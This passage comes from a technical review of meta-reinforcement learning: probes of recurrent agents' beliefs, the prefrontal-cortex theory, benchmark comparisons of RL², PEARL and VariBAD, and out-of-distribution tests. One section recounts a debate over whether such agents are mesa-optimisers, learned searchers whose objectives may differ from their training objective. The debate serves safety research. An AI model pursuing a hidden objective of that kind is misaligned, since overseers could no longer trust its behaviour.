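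They then compared the loops with the agents' routes and found that similar routes had similarly placed loops. The ten strongest correlations between the two sets all exceeded 0.7. In a random network made to output the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three.

In the most informative test, Li and colleagues took the hidden state of an adapted agent, kept only the directions most closely related to the route, and replaced the rest with random values. The agent went straight to the goal, typically settling into its route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only the route-related directions, the agent had to explore again. This test shows that the agent uses the information in those directions, whereas decoding and state-machine simulation show only that the information is present.

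Once the agent has found the goal, little uncertainty remains for a belief to represent, and the agent uses something closer to a route than to a belief. Li and colleagues leave the earlier phase, in which the agent works out the task, to future research.

### What "a learned learning algorithm" could mean

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the brain does something similar to RL². In their account, the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it form a recurrent network. Dopamine signals the difference between expected and received reward, and slowly adjusts the network's connections. If the animal faces a series of related tasks, this slow process creates a second learning algorithm in the network's activity, which handles fast learning within each task.

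The theory would explain why neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode the quantities that a learning algorithm needs. In one experiment, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time, and their neurons encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options. Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that units in an artificial network trained on the same task encoded all of these, even though its weights were fixed during the test. Like people and the 2016 agent, the network learned faster when payouts were volatile, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

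The fitted learning rates were thousands of times larger than the rate of 0.00005 used for the weight updates. This supports the claim that the fast process differs from the slow one, though the rates aren't directly comparable, since the fitted ones describe changes in choices and the other describes changes in weights. The simulations aimed for qualitative similarity and did not fit the data closely. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick's summary for DeepMind lists six recreated experiments, including a classic one in which monkeys learned how to learn which of two new objects hid food. Neuroscientists have since developed the idea in papers including *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) and *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026).

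The 2018 paper calls the network's fast process a full reinforcement learning procedure because it balances exploration and exploitation, represents value and improves its policy. An agent that counts wins and losses and looks up the best arm also meets this standard. AI safety researchers have asked about something more specific, the *mesa-optimiser*, a term introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective. The researchers worry that this objective could differ from the one the model was trained on.

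In the post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), Adam Scholl called the prefrontal-cortex work "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization". Scholl took it as tentative evidence that training tends to produce such systems, because the researchers said a learning algorithm had emerged even though they had not set out to build one.

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that basic theory predicts the result. In a bandit with unknown payouts, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, so an agent trained successfully will learn to use them. Shah was willing to call this a learned learning algorithm. But a policy that performs well might search, or it might have memorised what to do after each kind of history, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. Shah therefore considered the paper almost no evidence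 about search.

Hubinger agreed that the results were not evidence about the model's internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, noting that it had described the DeepMind and OpenAI work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. The two positions are compatible, since a system can be the closest known candidate without anyone having shown that it is a mesa-optimiser.

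Scholl also said it was hard to imagine how the maze agents could find exits quickly without something like search, and noted that the agent's choices in the two-step task resembled planning. Shah replied that if "search" is defined broadly enough to cover all such behaviour, any generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and the experiments can't make that more or less likely. An agent that only tracked which state was probably the good one would also produce the two-step results.

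Another commenter suggested that the agent that chooses between two images might only follow a rule such as "pick the image that paid recently". Someone replied that meta-trained networks also learn the statistics that a Bayes-optimal agent would use. Mikulik and colleagues' results, published later that year, support this reply for simple bandits, but they don't support the claim that the network searches. In a bandit, the Bayes-optimal agent can use a table of scores computed in advance, so all the planning can be done before the first pull. The reply included a 2002 description of this arrangement as "compiling" a learning strategy and loading it into an agent.

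Even perfect simulation in both directions would not show how a network computes its outputs, because the method compares the states and outputs of two machines at each step but not the computation within a step. A network that predicts several possible futures and picks the best could have exactly the same states and outputs as one that looks up the answer. None of these experiments tested what objective a network pursues, so they also give no evidence for or against the safety worry.

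To find out whether an agent searches, researchers would have to examine the network's activity during a single decision. They could look for activity that represents scores for actions the agent doesn't take, change one of those scores, and check whether the choice changes. Li and colleagues' intervention is a step toward this test, but it acts on the route an agent has already found, when there is little left to search for.

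## Comparisons in simulated robot control

Carrying out the chosen action is trivial in a bandit or a small gridworld, but a simulated robot also has to learn to run, and knowing the task doesn't help until it can. The best-known comparisons of RL² with decoupled variants use such robots, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### The standard locomotion tests

The robots move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of tasks, taken from earlier work on gradient-based methods:

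| Family | Robot | What varies between tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahDir | Cheetah-like runner, six joints | Forwards or backwards | 2 |
| HalfCheetahVel | The same | Target speed | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| AntDir | Four-legged, eight joints | Forwards or backwards | 2 |
| AntGoal | The same | Goal position | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| HumanoidDir | Human-like | Direction on a plane | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
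| Walker | Two-legged, six joints | Physics of the body | 40 for training, 10 for testing |

An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent observes the positions and velocities of its body parts, but not the target or the physical parameters.

In HalfCheetahDir and AntDir, the reward is mainly the robot's speed in the required direction, minus a small penalty for effort. The agent can identify its task by taking a few steps and checking whether the reward rises or falls. Each family has only two tasks, and training covers both, so neither family tests whether an agent generalises to new tasks.

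In HalfCheetahVel, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\lvert v_t - v^*\rvert - 0.05\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the robot's speed, $v^*$ is the target speed and $a_t$ is the vector of joint torques. The agent knows its own action, so it can in principle subtract the effort penalty. The robot starts almost at rest and the target lies between 0 and 3, so the very first reward is already close to $-v^*$. At a speed of 1, a gap of 0.5 could mean a target of 0.5 or 1.5, but a slight change of speed settles the question.

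In Walker, by contrast, every task rewards running forwards. The tasks vary in 65 physical coefficients, such as body mass and friction, and the agent has to infer what it needs to know about them from how its body responds. It is unclear how much it needs to know, since one cautious gait might work for many bodies.

### PEARL's results

Rakelly and colleagues compared PEARL with RL² and two gradient-based methods, MAML and ProMP. They trained the other methods for up to 100 million steps and averaged all results over three random seeds. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data, and its final return was 50% to 100% higher in five of the six task families.

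These scores leave out the start of each trial. PEARL's return was counted only after it had collected two episodes in the new task. Rakelly and colleagues found that RL² did much better on these tests than earlier papers had reported. They suggested this was because they had trained it with PPO and chosen better settings.

### VariBAD's results

Zintgraf and colleagues used four of the families: AntDir, HalfCheetahDir, HalfCheetahVel and Walker. They tested VariBAD, RL², PEARL, ProMP and E-MAML over the first five episodes in a new task, with five seeds. They also used PPO to train a reference policy that received the true task description.

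Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and they came close to the reference policy. RL² got less reward than VariBAD on HalfCheetahDir, and it learned more slowly and less stably. PEARL did well only from the third episode on. Because it acts on one sampled task at a time, it sometimes ran right for the whole first or second episode when the task was to run left.

On Walker, performance declined late in training, so Zintgraf and colleagues chose to evaluate the versions of VariBAD and the reference policy from the halfway point.

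Hoppmann and Scholz point out that RL² adapted about as fast as VariBAD, which suggests that the recurrent network itself plays a large part in fast adaptation. The first-episode results support this. PEARL and VariBAD both train task inference separately, but VariBAD's results resembled those of RL² rather than PEARL. Unlike PEARL, VariBAD and RL² update their estimate of the task at every step.

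### How the scored episode changes the ranking

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different parts of the trial. Rakelly and colleagues ignored the first two episodes, where PEARL is weakest. Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to maximise return in the first episode and considered later ones not directly relevant to that goal.

Suppose one agent identifies the task within a few steps and earns a reward of 900 in every episode. Another earns 0 in the first episode, 500 in the second and 1,200 in each later episode, because it is slower to identify the task but runs faster once it has. The first agent does better if only the first episode counts, but the second does better if only the third counts. If every episode counts, the second agent trails until the seventh episode, when its total reaches 6,500 against 6,300.

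The appropriate score depends on the use. Two poor episodes are acceptable for a robot that will do the same job for months, but not for one that might fall down a staircase in its first episode.

### Recurrent agents with better training

Both comparisons trained RL² with PPO. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that recurrent agents often looked weak because researchers had implemented them poorly. They found that almost no two earlier papers had built the recurrent baseline the same way.

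Their own agent was an end-to-end recurrent agent with off-policy training, using either soft actor-critic (SAC), as PEARL does, or a similar algorithm called TD3. They identified several choices that mattered:

- **Separate memories.** The actor and the critic each need their own recurrent network. With a shared one, the agent failed on two simple tasks, apparently because the critic's much larger gradients drowned out the actor's.
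- **Learning algorithm.** On an ant robot whose velocity readings were hidden, replacing TD3 with SAC raised the average return from 311 to 2,124.
- **Sequence length.** On HalfCheetahVel, training on sequences of 400 steps instead of 64 improved the return from −85.2 to −74.6. On some other problems, shorter sequences worked better.
- **Inputs.** Adding the previous reward helped when the observation left out something that the reward revealed.

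The choice between LSTM and GRU made little difference in general.

This agent matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, but only six of the 21 were meta-reinforcement learning tests. On three of these six, Ni and colleagues compared their agent with an off-policy version of VariBAD. Their agent did better on two navigation tasks and at least as well on HalfCheetahVel. On the other three, they compared it with the original VariBAD. Their agent clearly did better on HalfCheetahDir, with an average return of 4,189, but did worse on AntDir and HumanoidDir.

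Ni and colleagues attribute the new recurrent agent's two losses to the learning algorithm, because on-policy methods tend to do better than off-policy ones in these environments even when the agent knows the task. Their results on AntDir support this, since the older RL² agent, trained with the on-policy method PPO, also beat the new agent there. The loss to VariBAD on AntDir is therefore poor evidence for decoupling.

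### Recurrent hypernetworks

Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, considered this evidence inconclusive. They objected that Ni and colleagues had compared their recurrent agent with only one method designed for meta-reinforcement learning and had tuned the agent more than the other method. They also noted that the recurrent agent won on one of the four MuJoCo families, drew on one and lost on two.

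Their own proposal keeps RL²'s end-to-end training but changes how memory affects the policy. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Here, the recurrent network feeds a hypernetwork, which generates a new policy at every step:

$$\phi_t = W u_t + b, \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\phi_t}(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

The vector $u_t$ summarises the history, and $\phi_t$ contains all the policy's weights. Training starts with $W = 0, so every history initially produces the same policy, with weights $b$. The agent then learns how the policy should differ between tasks. The agent performed much worse with a standard initialisation.

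Beck and colleagues compared this agent with plain RL², VariBAD with a hypernetwork, and several methods that learn to predict a task description supplied during training. They gave every method the same tuning budget of five learning rates, with three seeds per rate. They used the same four task families as Zintgraf and colleagues, with trials of one episode, or two for Walker, and measured return over the whole trial.

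The recurrent hypernetwork outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on HalfCheetahDir and AntDir. On HalfCheetahVel, all the methods were close, with the hypernetwork slightly ahead. On Walker, one of the methods trained on task descriptions learned faster and another reached a slightly higher return. These differences were small, although Beck and colleagues had expected Walker to favour task inference because it has the largest space of tasks.

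Plain RL² was a weak baseline in these experiments, partly because this version's policy receives the current state only through the recurrent network's output. VariBAD's policy also receives the state directly. When Beck and colleagues gave the RL² policy the state as a separate input, it improved, doing about as well as the hypernetwork on AntDir and HalfCheetahVel but worse on the other two task families. Some of the advantage that earlier papers attributed to a separate inference signal may therefore have come from giving the policy direct access to the state.

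Beck and colleagues suggest that this connection matters because it affects how sensitive the policy is to its memory. If the state arrives only through the memory vector, the policy has to react strongly to small changes in that vector, which could make training unstable. On Walker, the two worst agents were also the most sensitive. This preliminary analysis covered only one family and doesn't establish that sensitivity caused the poor results.

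Adding a task-prediction loss to the recurrent hypernetwork in a gridworld lowered return, whether the loss had a weight of 10% or 50%. This fits the view that the two objectives interfere when they train the same network, and here the better remedy was to drop the prediction loss.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these robots, but few of them isolate the effect of separating task inference from control.

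The most controlled of them compares types of memory. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, trained every agent end to end with SAC and gave them identical policy and value networks. The memories were an LSTM, a small transformer and MATE, which simply adds up a learned embedding of each transition:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} E_\psi(x_i).$$

MATE's memory is a sum, so it ignores the order of the transitions, as PEARL's encoder does. With suitable embeddings, it can reproduce PEARL's product of Gaussians exactly, because precisions add when Gaussians are multiplied. But MATE has no separate loss for task inference. On AntDir, HalfCheetahVel and two families with varying body parameters, it learned about as fast as the other two memories and reached similar returns, so these tests give little reason to prefer any of the three. The results do show that an order-free memory can work without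 PEARL's decoupled training.

Najar and colleagues ran RL², VariBAD and PEARL as baselines for METTA on HalfCheetahVel, with five seeds and a limited training budget. METTA had strong returns from the first episode. But the baselines kept the default settings from their published code, and a limited budget favours methods that learn quickly, even if slower ones would eventually reach higher returns.

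Meng and colleagues report the largest gap. They tested ReMAP on four simulated robots that had to reach a target speed or position, forwards or backwards. At the last time step, ReMAP's squared tracking error was 94.75% to 99.79% lower than that of the baselines, which included RL² and PEARL. But ReMAP also trains separate controllers for each robot on a curriculum, so the gap is not due to decoupled inference alone. The formula that generates the controllers' commands contains the target value, so the comparison is fair only if ReMAP has to infer that value, as RL² and PEARL do.

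Other comparisons use different tests. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) tests its baselines, which include RL², VariBAD and PEARL, on speeds, directions and body masses left out of training. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on recorded data from eight similar task families and tests them on extreme parameter values. Soufi Enavati and colleagues compare CRAFT with RL² and VariBAD only on robot-arm tasks, and describe variation in position or velocity as narrow.

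The 2023 result still stands. With equal tuning and the same learning algorithm, an end-to-end recurrent agent can match or beat decoupled ones on the standard locomotion tests if its policy has a suitable architecture. The original RL² design usually does worse.

### What else differs between the agents

PEARL's advantage over RL² comes from both its separately trained encoder and its use of SAC instead of PPO. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute PEARL's data efficiency to off-policy training, which they regard as separate from their own contribution. Their results also suggest that the learning algorithm affects final return. In later episodes, PEARL slightly outscored the reference policy. Better task inference can't explain this, because the reference policy knew the task from the start. Zintgraf and colleagues think the likely reason is that PEARL used SAC and the reference policy used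 PPO.

A test of decoupling therefore has to keep the algorithm fixed, as Beck and colleagues did. The comparison between PEARL and RL² used different algorithms. SAC is not always better, as the results of Ni and colleagues on AntDir show.

Ni and colleagues tried many combinations of design choices and reported the one that did best across each benchmark. They chose the combination and reported its score using the same four seeds, which biases the score somewhat upward. VariBAD's results came from its published learning curves, so they did not benefit from this selection. The METTA comparison is probably biased the other way, against its baselines, because they kept their default settings.

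A hypernetwork has to output every weight of the policy. In Beck and colleagues' policy, the connections between the two hidden layers alone have 256 × 128 = 32,768 weights. The full agent is therefore much larger than plain RL², which may partly explain its advantage over RL². Its lead over VariBAD is harder to explain by size, because that version of VariBAD also had a hypernetwork.

Most of these papers used three to five seeds, and averages over so few can be unreliable. In a robot-arm experiment, an earlier paper reported a mean score of 23.9 for VariBAD with a hypernetwork, from three seeds. Beck and colleagues ran three more and got 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9, a mean of 18.4. Their locomotion plots show 68% confidence intervals, which would miss the true mean about a third of the time even if perfectly calibrated. The wide gaps on HalfCheetahDir and AntDir are more trustworthy than the small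 ones on HalfCheetahVel and Walker.

Some of the methods that Beck and colleagues tested received task descriptions during training, unlike RL² and VariBAD. The recurrent hypernetwork's result is more impressive because it beat several of these methods with less information.

An agent that needs less data can still take longer to train. On one navigation task, the recurrent agent of Ni and colleagues took 12 hours to train for a million steps, while off-policy VariBAD took 2.3 hours. Zintgraf and colleagues estimated that a full run on HalfCheetahDir takes about 24 hours for PEARL, 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL².

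### What the locomotion tests can and cannot measure

The reward functions support Liu and colleagues' criticism that these benchmarks hardly test deliberate exploration. In the direction and speed tests, almost any movement earns a reward that reveals something about the target. In HalfCheetahDir, VariBAD's estimate of the task settled within a few steps. PEARL explores by posterior sampling, which can do very badly when the useful information is on a sign or a map, but on these benchmarks it has only about two poor episodes. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would go out of its way to look for information.

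The sparse-reward navigation task of Rakelly and colleagues is harder to solve without exploring, and PEARL began to adapt in it after about five episodes on average. But the robot in this task is a moving point, so the agent doesn't have to learn to run.

The locomotion tests are better at measuring whether one network can learn several skilled behaviours from a reasonable amount of training data and switch between them quickly. In Walker, the agent must also adapt to an unfamiliar body. The tests can also show whether an agent keeps what it has learned when a new episode begins.

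On HalfCheetahVel, RL² sometimes did worse in its second episode than in its first. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the return to a standing start disrupts the hidden state. They also suggest that once the robot is running at the right speed, the agent can read the target from its own velocity and no longer has to remember it, so the reset removes the only record of the target. VariBAD is less prone to this problem because its embedding is trained to keep describing the task. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, and the drop may be due to implementation details, since earlier work by Mishra and others did not find it.

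## Tests on tasks outside the training distribution

Most of the locomotion comparisons drew their training and test tasks from the same distribution. A deployed robot may face a heavier load, a longer task or an object that nobody simulated. Few theoretical guarantees cover such cases. In the two-arm bandit, for example, an agent trained where arm U was rarely good never tries it, even if U is good in most later tasks.

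How an agent is likely to fail depends on how far the test task is from training:

| Shift | Example | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same distribution | A new maze of the same size | The network may have memorised its training tasks |
| Longer trial | Five episodes after training on two | The memory may drift |
| Parameter outside the trained range | A larger maze, or a goal in a new area | Task inference, or the policy's response to an unfamiliar belief |
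| New kind of task | A skill absent from training | Any of these, and the policy may lack the necessary movements |

Zintgraf and colleagues predicted two problems for VariBAD when the training and test distributions differ. Inference would go wrong because the learned prior or the learned update would no longer fit, and the policy would not be able to interpret the changed belief. Suppose the goal was always in the eastern half of the maze during training but is in the western half at test time. The encoder has learned that western cells never hold the goal. Once the agent has found every eastern cell empty, no training task fits the evidence, so the encoder's output may mean very little. Even if someone corrected the belief by hand, the policy would receive an input it never received in training, and the agent might not go west.

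An RL² agent can fail in both ways too. The causes are harder to tell apart, because one network does both jobs.

### New draws from the same distribution

Duan and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 small mazes. The agent from their best run found the target in the first episode in 99.3% of new mazes drawn from the same distribution.

How many training tasks an agent needs depends on how many things can vary between tasks. Grigsby and colleagues built a test called ColorGrid, in which an agent moves across a 9×9 grid and two hidden variables change independently from task to task. One scrambles the positions the agent observes, so its apparent position jumps when it moves to the next cell. The other sets the reward in each cell. An off-policy version of RL² did better on new tasks when it had trained on more scramblings or more sets of rewards, but it needed a large variety of both to do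 about as well as in training. The agent learned from recordings of random actions, which Grigsby and colleagues consider slightly unfair to it. Still, the result suggests that training on thousands of reward functions doesn't make up for having seen only a few environments.

A good training score doesn't guarantee success even at this first step. Najar and colleagues trained METTA on 100 combinations of start and goal in a 7×7 maze and tested it on 24 others. METTA's policy normally receives the current state directly, as well as the memory's output. When they removed the direct state input, training success stayed high but test success fell sharply. Replacing the memory with a simpler one had a similar effect.

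For new draws, it is possible to calculate a guarantee. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, start from a performance level $B$ that the user requires. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected performance in task $M$, then

$$S(B) = \Pr_{M \sim p(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \ge B\right]$$

is the proportion of tasks in which the policy meets the requirement. Their method samples some tasks, runs the policy several times in each, and computes a lower limit on its performance in each task. It then counts how many of these limits fall below $B$ and converts the count into a statement of the form "with 99% confidence, $S(B)$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$".

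Suppose each task's performance is known exactly, and the policy meets the requirement in all 250 sampled tasks. If it met the requirement in only 98.2% of all tasks, the probability of meeting it in all 250 would be $0.982^{250}$, or about 1%. The user can therefore be 99% confident that the policy meets the requirement in at least about 98.2% of all tasks. The actual certificate is weaker because it also allows for errors in the estimate for each task.

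In tests that included simulated runners and walkers of varying mass and size, the guarantees held and were fairly close to the measured performance. These policies received the mass and size as inputs, so they didn't have to infer them. The method should also work for an RL² agent, as long as each run is a complete trial that starts with a cleared memory. However, the guarantee applies only to new tasks from the sampled distribution, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave shifted distributions to future work.

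### Longer trials

Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on trials of two episodes and then let it continue for five. They also tested it on mazes of 9×9 cells, although all the training mazes were 5×5. The step counts are averages over successful episodes:

| Episode | Small mazes: success | Small mazes: steps | Large mazes: success | Large mazes: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 52.4 | 97.1% | 180.1 |
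| 2 | 99.6% | 39.1 | 96.7% | 151.8 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 42.6 | 95.8% | 169.3 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 43.5 | 95.6% | 162.3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 43.9 | 96.1% | 169.3 |

The small-maze test changed only the length of the trial, which had been two episodes in training. The agent still found the target almost every time, but its paths were shortest in the second episode. They were 13 steps shorter than in the first, and by the fifth episode the agent had lost just over a third of that improvement. The maze stayed the same throughout the trial, so the likely cause is a gradual loss of information from the hidden state. RL² had a similar but more severe problem in VariBAD's gridworld, where its return dropped once the trial exceeded the four episodes used in training.

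Agents whose memory has a more rigid structure seem to cope better. Najar and colleagues trained METTA on HalfCheetahVel trials of five episodes, and its returns stayed stable when they tested it on trials of 25. METTA's within-episode memory resets every episode, so only its collection of episode summaries grows beyond the size seen in training. That probably explains the stability, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

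Grigsby and colleagues found a larger effect with their agent, MetaBFM. After training on trials of three episodes, it was still improving its estimate of the task after 20 episodes. MetaBFM can estimate the reward function with a fixed statistical formula instead of a learned memory, and the formula works for any amount of data.

### Parameters beyond the trained range

The large mazes test whether the maze agent's search strategy works at a larger scale. Success in the first episode fell only from 99.3% to 97.1%, but Duan and colleagues also raised the time limit from 250 to 1,000 steps per episode. With that much time, a high success rate shows that the agent kept exploring without getting stuck, but is weak evidence that it searched efficiently.

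The agent improved less between episodes in the large mazes than in the small ones. Its second path was no longer than its first in 91.7% of cases in the small mazes and 71.4% in the large ones. Two unrelated searches of the same maze would meet this criterion at least half the time, so the agent still used what it had learned in the large mazes, but much less reliably. On average, the second path was 25% shorter than the first in the small mazes and 16% shorter in the large ones.

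Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent had not learned to act optimally in larger mazes. Its memory may have been too small, since a longer route takes more information to store, or it may have used that memory poorly. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

A test called Wind changes the goal's location instead of the scale. The agent is a point that has to reach a hidden goal on a circle while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM and a conventional meta-reinforcement learning agent with winds from all directions but no goals in the upper-left quadrant, then tested both on goals there. MetaBFM did significantly better in that quadrant and nearly matched the conventional agent in the three quadrants used in training.

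MetaBFM builds on *behaviour foundation models*, which learn to pursue many possible objectives without being given any rewards. The model learns a list of features $\phi(s)$ that describes each state, and it represents an objective as a vector of weights $z$, so that the reward is approximately $\phi(s)^\top z$. Its policy practises with many different values of $z$. In a new task, the agent fits $z$ to the rewards it has received:

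$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2 .$$

MetaBFM uses a Bayesian version of this regression and draws a new $z$ from the resulting belief at every step. It can also ignore $z$ and follow rewards like a conventional agent, and the user chooses between the two modes. Only the regression mode succeeded in the excluded quadrant.

This design addresses both problems that Zintgraf and colleagues predicted. The regression was not learned from the training goals, so it has no bias toward treating the upper-left quadrant as empty. The policy was also trained on values of $z$ that no training reward produced, so an unusual estimate may still resemble one it was trained on. Both advantages could be lost if the agent had never entered the quadrant, because its features might describe that area badly and its policy might be unable to reach it.

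Changes in dynamics are harder to handle this way, because the regression estimates only the reward. In another experiment, Grigsby and colleagues trained models to make a simulated humanoid copy recorded human movements, and measured the average error in its joint positions. Under unfamiliar wind and gravity, a model trained without such variation had an error of 194.7. Training across a range of winds and gravities reduced the error to 151.6. Adding a module that infers the dynamics, with its own prediction loss, reduced it only slightly further, to 145.9. Within the trained range, the module helped more, lowering the error from 132.7 to 121.5.

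### A new objective for a familiar body

Some test tasks differ from the training tasks in kind. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to walk with 10,000 different two-legged bodies, using the same reward for walking forwards. They then tested the agents on new bodies and five other objectives. Standing and running were close to walking forwards, but crouching, walking in a crouch, and walking backwards required behaviour that the training reward had not encouraged.

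The conventional agent failed on the last three. The theory predicts this failure because the objective never changed in training, so the agent had no reason to use rewards to work out what to do. If the agent is asked to walk backwards and instead walks forwards at full training speed, it gets no reward, but it never learned to treat this as evidence that the objective is different.

MetaBFM's regression mode kept improving on all three new objectives well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. On the original walking task, though, it was noticeably weaker than the conventional agent, while MetaBFM's reward-following mode performed about as well as that agent. A user therefore has to know whether a task is familiar before choosing a mode, or try both. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest choosing the mode with validation tasks or with a rule applied during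 deployment.

### Meta-World: new goals and new skills

Meta-World is a set of 50 skills for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object, pressing a button or opening a door. Researchers use it in three main formats:

- **ML1** uses a single skill. The goal position varies and is hidden from the agent, which has to find it by trial and error.
- **ML10** has ten training skills and five held-out ones.
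- **ML45** has 45 training skills and five held-out ones.

The positions of objects and goals also vary within each skill. ML1 tests agents on new positions drawn from the training distribution, while ML10 and ML45 also test them on held-out skills. A high score on ML1 does not show whether an agent can learn to open a drawer after training only on pressing buttons.

Meta-World scores from different papers are hard to compare because the benchmark has changed several times. An early version used different reward scales for different skills, so an agent could partly identify the skill from the size of its rewards. A later version made the scales more consistent. In 2025, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues released *Meta-World+*, a standardised revision that corrected the rewards and the way the benchmark hides goals.

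Whether the agent can see the goal also matters. Najar and colleagues hid the goal in ML1 but showed it in ML10 and ML45. There, the object and goal positions could change between episodes, and only the skill stayed the same throughout a trial. The agent had to recognise the skill and carry it out, but didn't have to search for the goal. Grigsby and colleagues hid the goal in both ML1 and ML45, which makes the held-out skills in ML45 harder.

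### Scores on held-out skills

With goals visible, METTA succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on the held-out skills of both ML10 and ML45. Under a common protocol, Najar and colleagues compared it with other methods, including RL², VariBAD and ECET, a transformer agent that Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2025). METTA led by up to about 40 percentage points. The other methods kept their default settings, so some of that lead may come from differences in tuning.

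An average over five skills can also hide large differences between them. A score of 50% could mean that the agent succeeds half the time at every skill, or that it has mastered two or three and fails at the rest. Najar and colleagues found that METTA's internal representations of test tasks lay close to those of related training tasks. The agent may therefore succeed by treating a new skill as a variation on one it already knows, which is useful but would not help with a skill unlike any it already knows.

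An earlier method, SDVT, explicitly relies on this kind of overlap. In *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (2023), Lee, Cho and Sung extended VariBAD to represent each skill as a combination of simpler subtasks, such as reaching and gripping, and also trained the policy on imagined combinations. SDVT outperformed previous methods on both ML10 and ML45, which suggests that a decoupled design can benefit from a representation made of reusable parts.

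Grigsby and colleagues report that MetaBFM performed near-perfectly on six ML1 skills and about as well as the conventional agent on the 45 training skills of ML45, but failed in both modes on the five held-out skills. In regression mode, success stayed near zero however much randomness they allowed in the estimate of the task. They give no score for the conventional agent in their discussion of the held-out skills, so it is unclear whether MetaBFM's design helped or hurt there. The Meta-World results also come from a single training run.

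To narrow down the cause, Grigsby and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which the agent had a new and much simpler objective in all 50 environments, which was to move its gripper to a hidden point. They chose only points near places the gripper had already visited during exploration. The regression mode kept improving over many episodes, while the reward-following mode stayed near chance. MetaBFM could therefore pursue a new objective when it already had the necessary movements.

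The held-out skills may require movements that the agent never learned. If so, better task inference would not help, because an agent that knows it should open a box still needs to know how to grip the lid. This problem differs from the two that Zintgraf and colleagues named, since it would remain even if the agent's belief were correct and the policy could interpret it. But the experiment doesn't rule out a problem with inference. Moving towards a point is unusually easy to infer as an objective, because the reward rises steadily as the gripper approaches.

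### What the generalisation bound says

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives a limit on how much return an agent can lose when it moves from its training tasks to a different distribution. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, $M_1,\dots,M_n$ the training tasks, $\theta$ the weights learned in meta-training, and $w_i$ the parameters of the policy after it has adapted to task $i$. Then, on average,

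$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(w_i; M_i \mid \theta)}{n}}\right).$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the two distributions, using the KL divergence $D$. The second measures how much information the weights contain about the particular training tasks, and so reflects memorisation. The third measures how much information each adapted policy contains about its own task.

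More training tasks can reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the goal is never in the west during training, adding more mazes with eastern goals doesn't bring the training distribution closer to the test distribution. Liu also splits the mismatch into differences in starting states, transitions and rewards, which can in principle help identify what kind of variation is missing.

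The result assumes that the training tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that there are finitely many states and actions, that episodes have finite length, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It concerns the average loss and gives no guarantee for any particular task.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return can't exceed 100. The first term alone reaches 100 when $D$ is 0.5, and beyond that point the bound gives no information. If the reward in a maze cell is always 0 in training and always 1 in testing, Liu's formula for the mismatch becomes infinite.

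The third term is a problem even without any shift. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, and the agent always adapts to a different policy for each. The adapted policy then identifies the task, so it carries $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, nats of information about it. The third term becomes $100 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.69}$, or about 118, which is more than the largest possible return. Even in this simple case, the bound is therefore uninformative for an agent that adapts well. Liu notes that this term doesn't vanish with more training tasks, and attributes it to the uncertainty of adapting to each task.

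Liu also considers an agent that trains on a broad set of tasks but faces only some of them at test time. The limit is then a sum over all training tasks divided by the number of relevant ones, so adding tasks that have little to do with the target can loosen it. Performance can still improve when the limit is looser. In ColorGrid, for example, adding variety helped the agent, though the added tasks came from the same distribution as the test tasks.

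### Remedies that widen the training distribution

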